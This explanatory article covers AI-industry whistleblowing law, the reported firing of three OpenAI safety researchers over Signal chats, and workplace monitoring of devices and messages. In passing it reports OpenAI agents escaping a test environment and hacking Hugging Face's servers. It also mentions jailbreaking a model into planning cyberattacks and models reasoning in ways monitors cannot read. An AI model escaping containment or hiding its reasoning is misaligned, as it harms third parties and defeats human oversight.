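# Whistleblowing at AI companies: reporting channels, legal protections, and why insiders use personal devices and disappearing messages

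## What does whistleblowing mean at an AI company?

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The insider is usually an employee, though *Protecting Whistle-blowers* (2025), a drafting guide for governments by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, also counts contractors, interns, job applicants and former staff. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research institute LawAI, describes the core case as an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and reports it to the authorities. Whistleblower law bars the employer from punishing that employee, because punishment would discourage others from reporting.

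Much of the debate about AI whistleblowing concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their employees may learn that a model is dangerous well before anyone outside does. But the danger may not involve breaking any law, and employees have often signed agreements to keep company information confidential. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information, while the researchers say the company put its corporate interests before safety.

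### What insiders can see

Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped build a model are often the only ones with enough information and expertise to identify its risks. Governments could also learn about a model from safety tests before release, outside audits or incident reports, but as of June 2025 the United States required few of these. Bullock and Arnold also doubt that better regulation would make insiders redundant. Even in securities trading, which regulators understand fairly well, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

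Before a release, developers test a model for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. Employees know the results, while outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish. Employees may also know which safeguards the company added afterwards, whether colleagues thought those safeguards were easy to get around, and how much the company rushed the release because of competition. They may also know of security lapses that could let a foreign government or a criminal group steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

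Incidents at AI companies leave internal records. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI's researchers investigated by reading the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own report, but OpenAI had allowed it only a limited inquiry, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

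Model architectures are probably the hardest thing for an outsider to see. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read those steps for signs of trouble. Monitorability is how well humans can follow a model's reasoning this way. A new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and at first only the people working on it would know. Anthropic recently agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told its own employees to share information with them. Hindustan Times reports that it made an exception for model architectures because it saw a high risk of leaks.

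*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this kind of secrecy as the most important reason to pay attention to whistleblowing in AI. Insiders can be a source of information that trade secrecy and copyright law keep from outsiders.

### Employment, retaliation and secrecy

Most American employees work at will, which means that their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that particular reason. Whistleblower statutes create such exceptions, but as LawAI points out, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default. Congress has covered particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and states have added their own laws. Courts also typically forbid employers to fire someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy, which often protects employees who report a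 threat to public safety. Employees cannot rely heavily on this protection, because even a lawyer may be unable to predict how a court will apply it to a given set of facts.

Retaliation means harming someone because they made a report. UNODC lists dismissal, demotion and pay cuts, and less obvious forms such as an industry-wide agreement not to hire the person, an untrue reference, interference with a visa, a prosecution for breach of secrecy, or an investigation that the employer opens as a reprisal. It is hard to prove that the report caused the harm, because an employer can nearly always offer another explanation. UNODC therefore recommends that the law presume retaliation when the harm follows a report and leave the employer to prove otherwise.

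A protected disclosure is a report for which the law shields the reporter from retaliation. Protection depends on what the report is about, who receives it and whether the reporter reasonably believed it. A reporter who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. UNODC advises lawmakers to protect people who had reasonable grounds at the time, regardless of their motives.

Secrecy law, however, discourages disclosure. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and an employee who wrongfully discloses one can be sued or even prosecuted. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract term that forbids sharing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. OpenAI once pressed departing employees to accept both or lose their vested equity (shares or share-like units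 they had already earned), and apologised when the press reported it in 2024. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI thinks such agreements still deter people because nobody can be sure beforehand whether a court will enforce them.

### Who can receive a concern

The closest person an employee can report to is a manager, who may be able to fix the problem directly. Many companies also have a hotline or a compliance officer, so an employee can bypass a manager who is part of the problem. The board of directors can overrule the executives. Outside the company, a regulator with authority over the matter, if one exists, can investigate and perhaps impose penalties. Journalists and the public have no such powers, but publicity can force a company or a government to respond.

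Whistleblowers usually have weaker legal protection when they tell a wider audience. UNODC describes three tiers of reporting: inside the workplace, to the authorities, and to the public. It recommends protecting people who go straight to the authorities without trying the company first. For public disclosures it accepts extra conditions, such as that an earlier report led to no action within a reasonable time, that someone may destroy the evidence, or that the danger is imminent. The law firm Linklaters describes a similar structure in British law in *Blowing the whistle to the media*. Workers who tell their employer face the lightest requirements, while those who tell the press must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, have one of three recognised grounds for going outside, and act reasonably in all the circumstances.

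The usual justification is that the person closest to the problem can act soonest, and that a public accusation can damage third parties, reputations and ongoing investigations. AI also raises concerns about secrecy. LawAI argues that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights and algorithms by hiring away an employee who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. These seem good reasons for steering technical detail towards a regulator, but much weaker reasons for discouraging a public warning that contains none.

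The order has exceptions, and whistleblowers who don't know the rules can lose legal protection or a reward. *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers* (Andreadakis and Kafteranis, 2025) discusses a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, does not protect employees from retaliation if they report securities violations only inside the company. If someone goes to the press first and the SEC contacts them after reading the article, the SEC does not treat them as a "voluntary" informant, so they cannot qualify for a reward (Schepis, 2025). People still go public, often because they do not trust the institutions, and UNODC observes that publicity can serve them as a "life insurance policy" by exposing threats against them.

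External evaluators such as METR fit badly into this scheme. They are outsiders with no regulatory powers, but the company may have invited them to examine it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees might worry that talking to such reviewers would breach their confidentiality agreements. The worry is realistic. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, whose job was to work with METR, says the company told him that he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels".

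### Leakers, dissenters and signatories

A leaker passes confidential information to outsiders without permission, often anonymously. According to the Tech Worker Handbook, the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers, holds that journalists should never call a whistleblower's disclosure a leak. But the two can be difficult to tell apart. Ash, a commentator quoted by VOA, says leakers and anonymous whistleblowers use indistinguishable methods and differ in their intentions. Intentions are hard to establish, and UNODC wants the law to ignore them.

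A British case shows how one act can be both a leak and a legally protected disclosure. A civil servant gave the BBC an anonymous interview about the dangers facing people in Kabul during the government's evacuation from Afghanistan. Linklaters reports that an employment tribunal found the law protected her disclosure because a colleague had already made similar allegations public and ministers were denying them. The "leak" label has caused disputes at OpenAI before. In April 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a benign brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. When the news broke, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what information was involved.

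An employee who objects to a decision only inside the company can still be a whistleblower if the objection reports a danger to someone able to act on it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In a case like hers, a claim under a whistleblower statute would depend first on whether the objections counted as protected disclosures or only as disagreement about a product, and then on the company's reasons for firing her.

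People who sign an open letter typically state an opinion without revealing a secret. De Maria's *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* classes whistleblowing as a solo activity and protest as a group activity, which would make signatories protesters. Some people do both. Current and former OpenAI employees protested by writing the 2024 letter that demanded a "right to warn" about AI. They also engaged in conventional whistleblowing when they had their lawyers write to the SEC to argue that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke securities rules.

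### Dangerous but lawful

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegality, but many of the harms people fear from AI involve nothing illegal until they happen. Bullock and Arnold give an example. A routine test shows that a new model, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its restrictions), can plan and execute cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company, under pressure from competitors, adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to circumvent, otherwise ignores the danger, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee then reports the results confidentially to a government agency, and the company fires the employee.

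Before a disaster, it is at best uncertain whether the company has broken a law, so an employee who reports the danger can't be sure of legal protection. After one, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits. California has passed a law that protects some safety reports even without a legal violation, but only for catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An attack that cost tens of millions of dollars and injured few people could fall below that threshold.

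Other fields have this problem too. UNODC gives the example of a healthcare worker who fails to sterilise surgical instruments, which endangers patients but may not be a crime. It also reports that some countries expect whistleblowers to show that the conduct they report meets the legal definition of an offence, which few people can do without legal training. Even that training might not help much in AI, where little law is settled. Trade secret law has the same gap. A US federal statute lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

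Some laws protect workers who report danger, whether or not it involves illegal conduct. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and US federal employees have similar protection. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protection is generally weaker for private-sector workers than for public-sector workers, while private companies build most of the models.

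Writers disagree about how well the phrase "substantial and specific danger" would serve AI employees. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that an employee could struggle to prove such a danger, because the nature and timing of AI risks may be extremely hard to determine in advance and experts assess them differently. It points to a proposal that would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are more confident in the existing wording. Federal law has used it for decades, and they say courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold also support the standard, but expect it to exclude fears of highly speculative harm.

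The kind of report probably matters a lot. An employee reporting a failed safety test could name the model and the dangerous ability, and describe the likely damage. A plan to adopt a design that makes future models' reasoning harder to read is much less specific. It breaks no obvious law and injures nobody by itself, but it matters because of what people might later fail to notice. The three researchers say they were raising this concern inside OpenAI before it fired them.

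## What happened when OpenAI examined three safety researchers' phones?

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, to unlock their personal phones. The company was looking for the source of a leak about its models' internal design. About a week later it fired all three. The most detailed account is the Wall Street Journal's October story, which Hindustan Times syndicated. Much of it rests on what the researchers told the Journal. OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings or said exactly which rules the three broke.

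### The push to keep reasoning readable

Balesni and Korbak worked on monitorability before they joined OpenAI. In 2025 they led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. OpenAI hired Balesni and Korbak after they had published these views with some of its own leaders.

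In the summer of 2026, according to the Journal, some AI company employees were discussing efforts to build more opaque models, which could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models. Balesni posted a link to it on Slack, OpenAI's workplace chat, in a channel of about two dozen people, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

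By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal asking companies to agree not to pursue designs that stop humans from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he shared it with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and being authorised by OpenAI to speak to Greenblatt about it.

All three had also voiced their worries in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, collects some of their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and wrote that avoiding "neuralese" (reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of words) was among the best ways for the industry to lower that chance. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

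Wang campaigned for "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for this, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of staff at frontier developers.

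OpenAI may have wanted the three researchers gone because they were outspoken. But it had tolerated this for some time, which is some evidence for its claim that it doesn't fire people for speaking out.

### Korbak's work with METR

Nolan reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days of access after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The scope of the inquiry caused friction inside the company. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing its intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI still put him on the team working with METR, and he describes himself as its main technical contact.

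METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. Korbak, whose job required him to help the METR team, says he communicated with Greenblatt on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. That summer, Greenblatt was also discussing a policy proposal with another OpenAI employee, Balesni. A rule against sharing secrets would apply to both conversations, but Korbak had a much clearer reason than Balesni to discuss internal matters with Greenblatt.

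### The Astra story and the phones

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story claiming that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but said he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Two days later OpenAI released Astra. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors, all of whom support AI whistleblowers, points out that OpenAI's own documentation describes the model as harder to monitor.

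Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff the company was investigating the leak. Its security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They seem to have suspected that someone at OpenAI had told Greenblatt about the model's design and that he had passed the details to The Information. Greenblatt denies giving the site any confidential information and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. The three researchers also deny being the source.

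The security officers saw on the phones that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. This setting makes Signal delete messages from the participants' devices after a set time. The Journal does not say how many of the three had used it, but Balesni and Korbak both say that OpenAI's leaders gave it as a reason for firing them. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Its use is weak evidence of a leak, because it leaves the same empty chat whether or not someone leaked. The researchers also can't use the deleted messages to clear themselves.

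Many other people could have known about Astra's design. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites sources who said that anybody at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. If so, the leak may have had nothing to do with Greenblatt. But OpenAI has good reason to worry about its secrets. The same article reports that on 13 October the US Justice Department said federal agents had arrested a man who was then an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

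### The dismissals

About a week after the phone examinations, OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak described his meeting in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building, and he learned afterwards that Balesni and Wang had been fired too.

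The dismissals probably took place between 28 and 30 September, and the phone examinations around 21 to 23 September. Koch puts the dismissals two days after the White House accord of 29 September, in which OpenAI and other companies promised to work with outside auditors, but that date, 1 October, is when the news broke. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) is time-stamped 2:04 p.m. Eastern time on 1 October, or 11:04 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. If the 2 p.m. meetings were on San Francisco time, they happened on 30 September at the latest. The researchers wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had fired them "last week", which suggests the meetings were no earlier than 28 September.

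OpenAI's first statement said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI did not name the researchers or the outside organisation, or describe the information. A Journal reporter identified the three soon afterwards.

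Press reports differ on what kind of secret was involved. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would normally mean the computer systems it uses to train and run models. The Journal later wrote that the company suspected a leak about the models' internal designs. The investigation may have covered both, but only the model designs have an obvious connection to the researchers' campaign.

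### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The three wrote a joint letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They published it on X on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as writing that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings would make their former colleagues afraid to speak.

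The letter recommended that OpenAI keep its public promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and continue letting its safety researchers talk openly with peers elsewhere. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

An OpenAI research leader had already told staff in a 7 October memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three researchers had broken, OpenAI shared the memo but did not answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which summarises TechCrunch's report.

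OpenAI's research leaders replied in a public note on 9 October. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* notes that the company agreed with the researchers on one point, that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

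The researchers cite working norms, and OpenAI cites clear policies. Both could be right, because people in a fast-moving company may routinely use an unapproved app or talk to outsiders more freely than the written rules allow. In that case, the fairness of the dismissals would depend on whether managers knew about the practice and whether they warned anyone before enforcing the rules.

OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations is weak evidence of its motives because, as thezvi points out, the company would express strong support for them whether or not it meant it. He suggests clear and good rules on outside contact as a better early test, and the reply of 9 October contained none.

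### The reasons each researcher heard

All three say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. Public information about the reasons comes from their recollections of meetings and OpenAI's brief comments to the press, chiefly in the reports by the Journal and KJZZ.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
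|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; disappearing messages on Signal | Talking to METR was his job, and he shared no confidential information | He broke clear policies on sensitive information. Using Signal wasn't approved, but it was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations; disappearing messages on Signal | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he never shared its intellectual property | The same as for Korbak |
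| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | She broke clear policies on sensitive information, but the access itself was not the problem |

Korbak's account seems to have changed slightly. On 8 October he wrote that OpenAI had given no reason except the way he communicated with METR. The Journal later reported that he and Balesni both say leaders cited disappearing messages. These may be the same complaint, since "the way" he communicated could include the app he used. But saying that talking to METR was his job is a good reply if OpenAI objected to the conversations themselves, and a weaker one if it objected to his having them where it could keep no record.

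Balesni's defence depends on what he was authorised to discuss. Permission to discuss a proposal about monitorability would not necessarily have covered describing the designs that prompted it. He says he had removed the company's secrets, but they may have been hard to separate from the proposal, because asking companies to avoid a certain design can suggest that one of them is considering it. He invited OpenAI to send the three researchers any specific concerns in writing, and predicted that it would not because, he said, the firing was "pretextual".

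Wang's case has the least to do with Signal or outside evaluators. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive email in a phone app in September, told the executive soon afterwards and did not share the contents with anyone. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI hasn't said what it did object to, but it might have been how often she opened the inbox, which emails she read or what she did afterwards.

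OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private, and thezvi accepts that legal, ethical and practical reasons could stop the company from explaining itself even if it had a good case. Those reasons apply more to public statements than to a private letter telling each researcher what they did wrong. At-will employers usually do not have to write such a letter, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it. The lack of one therefore does not show that OpenAI had no case, but it does make the company's claim of a serious breach impossible to check.

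### Politicians and colleagues

On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". In August he had already led dozens of members of Congress in demanding information about security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 2 September he had complained that neither company had been open enough, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

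Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more cautious, writing in comments quoted by Nolan that he had no firm opinion on the firings because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The researchers, however, say they revealed no secrets, so their strongest claim to be whistleblowers rests on the warnings they gave inside OpenAI, including to a board member, about models that people could no longer monitor.

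Former OpenAI employees were openly suspicious. Girish Sastry wrote that the company "throws around vague explanations" and waits for people to forget. Pamela Mishkin told staff at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Current employees made no public comment, according to thezvi. However, Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Fear after the firings could explain the public silence, but employees rarely comment on a colleague's dismissal anyway.

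Koch and his co-authors went further than the public evidence supports when they saw hypocrisy in OpenAI promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. A company can invite evaluators in and still insist that staff talk to them through agreed channels, and OpenAI maintains that the misconduct went beyond those contacts. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but it has not obviously done so. In October it announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

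On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

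The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered Casar's earlier letter, which gave the lawmakers another reason to distrust its account. If the report is right, raising concerns internally did not always lead to changes, though nothing in it suggests that anyone punished the two employees. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the October letter.

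### Records that would settle the disputes

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated the three and fired them, and that it objected to the use of Signal. OpenAI does not seem to contest the Journal's report that its security team examined their personal phones. The central dispute is whether any of them passed on a secret. The investigation's findings should identify the information, the recipient and the evidence. Korbak's Slack messages to Greenblatt probably still exist, but some of the Signal messages may be unrecoverable. If so, the company may have relied on inference.

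Judging whether the rules were clear would require OpenAI's written policies on messaging apps and outside contacts in force that summer, and any instructions it gave staff for the METR inquiry. The message authorising Balesni to speak to Greenblatt would show what he was allowed to discuss. The useful records in Wang's case are her request to remove the access, the log of when she opened the inbox, and her message to the executive.

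OpenAI's motive is harder to document. Internal messages between the people who decided on the dismissals might show whether the researchers' advocacy came up. The researchers' claim of a pretext would look much stronger if records showed that many other employees used Signal for work and kept their jobs. The source of the Astra leak may never become public, since The Information has good reason to protect it.

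A lawsuit by the researchers could force OpenAI to hand over many of these records. None of the three appears to have sued or filed a complaint with an agency, though a complaint could be confidential. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The company says it has engaged constructively with his office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His case might bring out records of the METR inquiry, but probably not OpenAI's reasons for firing the three researchers.

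When Casar wrote in October, Democrats were in the minority and could not compel an answer. They will take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). A committee could then demand the investigation's findings and the policies that OpenAI says the researchers broke.

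## Why do insiders use personal devices and disappearing messages?

An employer can search most of what its staff write on company systems, but it usually can't read a Signal chat on an employee's own phone unless the employee hands the phone over. This makes Signal useful both to a worried safety researcher and to someone selling trade secrets. Insiders at AI companies have often spoken publicly about fearing retaliation but have rarely explained why they chose a particular app or setting. Korbak, who defended disappearing messages as normal security practice, is an exception.

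### What an employer can see on its own systems

A managed device is a computer or phone on which the employer has installed software to control or monitor it. The most basic software of this kind is a device-management program such as Microsoft's Intune. According to Microsoft's *What information can my organization see when I enroll my device?*, Intune never shows an employer the user's browsing history, emails, texts, photos, passwords or the content of their documents. It always shows the device's owner, model, serial number and operating system. On most company-owned devices, the employer can also see every installed app, including Signal. On a company-owned Windows computer, the employer can look up file names and running programs.

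But an employer can install more intrusive software on the same laptop. Microsoft also sells insider-risk tools, which search a company's records for signs of trouble and come with ready-made policies for leaks and for data theft by departing staff. Microsoft says that when a policy triggers an alert, investigators can open the related files and emails. Another feature, off by default, records the screen. An employer could use it to save the five minutes before and the ten minutes after someone downloads a secret research plan, or to record everything a particular employee does on screen. Microsoft requires a separate approval for each person recorded.

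Company accounts probably expose more than the laptop does, because the employer can search them no matter which device the employee used. Former OpenAI employees told Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, that everyone there constantly discusses work on Slack. Slack's *Export your workspace data* shows that employers on its two most expensive plans can export private channels and direct messages as well as public channels. On the top plan, they can export every conversation one person has had. Slack also lets those customers connect outside programs that copy all messages into a searchable archive, or scan them for confidential material and remove it.

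Google says it gives employers similar powers over Gmail, Drive and staff conversations with its Gemini chatbot, and over its workplace chat when the history setting is on. Drive's logs also record when someone views, edits, prints or downloads a document, along with that person's email address, according to Google's *Drive log events*. Outsiders normally appear as anonymous unless an employee shared the document with them by name.

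An employer that runs the office network can log which servers a computer contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Encryption normally hides the content of that traffic, but on a laptop it manages, the employer can install its own security certificate and use it to decrypt web pages as they pass through the network.

Companies do not usually publish which monitoring capabilities they use, but some details about AI companies have come out. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a report by The Information, based on one source, about how OpenAI looks for leakers. According to the report, when a news story about the company appears, its security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email. The program finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.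 It is unclear whether this has ever caught anyone. A list of people with access would normally include many who leaked nothing, so innocent employees also have reason to dislike the tool.

Meta records some of its US employees' keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements, with occasional snapshots of their screens, to train AI agents to use computers. It says it will not use the data in performance reviews. When employees asked whether they could opt out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth said they could not on a company laptop. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* also quotes him telling staff who were worried about the software recording their Gmail that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer".

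### What an employer can see on a personal phone

If an employee has never enrolled a phone in the company's management software, the employer cannot monitor activity on it. At most, when the phone joins the office Wi-Fi, the employer might see that it contacted Signal's servers, but not the messages or who received them.

Many people enrol their own phones to read work email. On an Android phone, this typically creates a "work profile", a separate compartment for work apps. Google's *What policies is my organization enforcing on my device?* says that the employer can manage that compartment and see details such as the phone's model and number, but not personal apps or data. Microsoft Intune usually shows an employer only the work apps on a personal device, though Microsoft notes that some configurations reveal more. Employees may not know which configuration their company has chosen.

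Keeping personal messages off work devices also depends on the employee. Signal can link a phone to a desktop app, and someone who links it to a work laptop puts their messages on a screen the employer may be recording. Employers sometimes ask to monitor personal devices too. xAI told the workers who train its Grok chatbot to install productivity-tracking software, even if they had only their own computers, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company’s Employees Under Surveillance*. The company later told them they could wait to install it.

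An employer can also ask to look at an employee's phone, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Encryption doesn't protect messages once the owner has unlocked the phone, so the employer can read whatever is still in the chat.

### How disappearing messages work in Signal

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt a message. Those devices still store readable copies, and a disappearing-message timer limits how long they keep them.

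Either person in a one-to-one chat can turn the timer on and choose any period up to four weeks. The setting applies to both people, but only to messages sent afterwards. Both people can see that the timer is on because an alert in the chat gives the new time, an icon appears at the top, and each message shows a countdown.

According to Signal, the countdown on a disappearing message starts for the sender when they send it and for the recipient when they read it. Suppose Alice sets a one-day timer and writes to Bob at 9 a.m. on Monday, but Bob doesn't read the message until 5 p.m. on Wednesday. Alice's copy disappears at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and Bob's at 5 p.m. on Thursday. When each countdown ends, Signal deletes the message from that device's storage.

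Several things can survive:

- **Pictures of the screen.** Bob can take a screenshot or photograph the message with another camera. Signal warns that the timer is not meant for people who distrust the person they are writing to.
- **The chat itself.** Anyone holding the unlocked phone can still see that Alice and Bob had a chat and that it has a timer. OpenAI's security officers noticed this on the researchers' phones. Once a message has gone, the app no longer shows whether the other person received or read it.
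- **Backups, for a while.** Signal's optional backup leaves out messages due to disappear within the next 24 hours, as Signal explains. A message with a four-week timer could therefore stay in the backup for most of that period. The phone replaces the backup every day, so the message then drops out, and nobody can open the backup without the user's recovery key.
- **Copies made by the phone.** FBI experts recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after someone had deleted the app, because the phone had saved copies in its notification storage. 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* reports that Apple has since corrected this and that the update removes the old copies.

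When messages are set to disappear, an employer without a forensic laboratory will usually find the chat empty or partly empty. Both people also lose their record of what they wrote, no matter who turned the timer on.

### Fear of monitoring

Insiders have said openly that they fear being punished. Six of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter withheld their names, and the letter said that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". After her dismissal, Wang wrote in a post reprinted by The Indian Express that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The people at Meta who spoke to Platformer were uneasy about the recording software itself, and some asked how the company would keep their health and financial information out of it.

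None of these statements is about Signal, but it is fairly safe to infer that people who fear retaliation and know their employer can search Slack will hold some conversations elsewhere. They may want to do this even for lawful ones, such as asking a colleague whether to sign an open letter.

Official channels do not always offer confidentiality either. After OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, the company commissioned an investigation, which concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. An employee with information about Altman would therefore have had a good reason to share it on a personal phone or stay silent.

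### Talking to a lawyer

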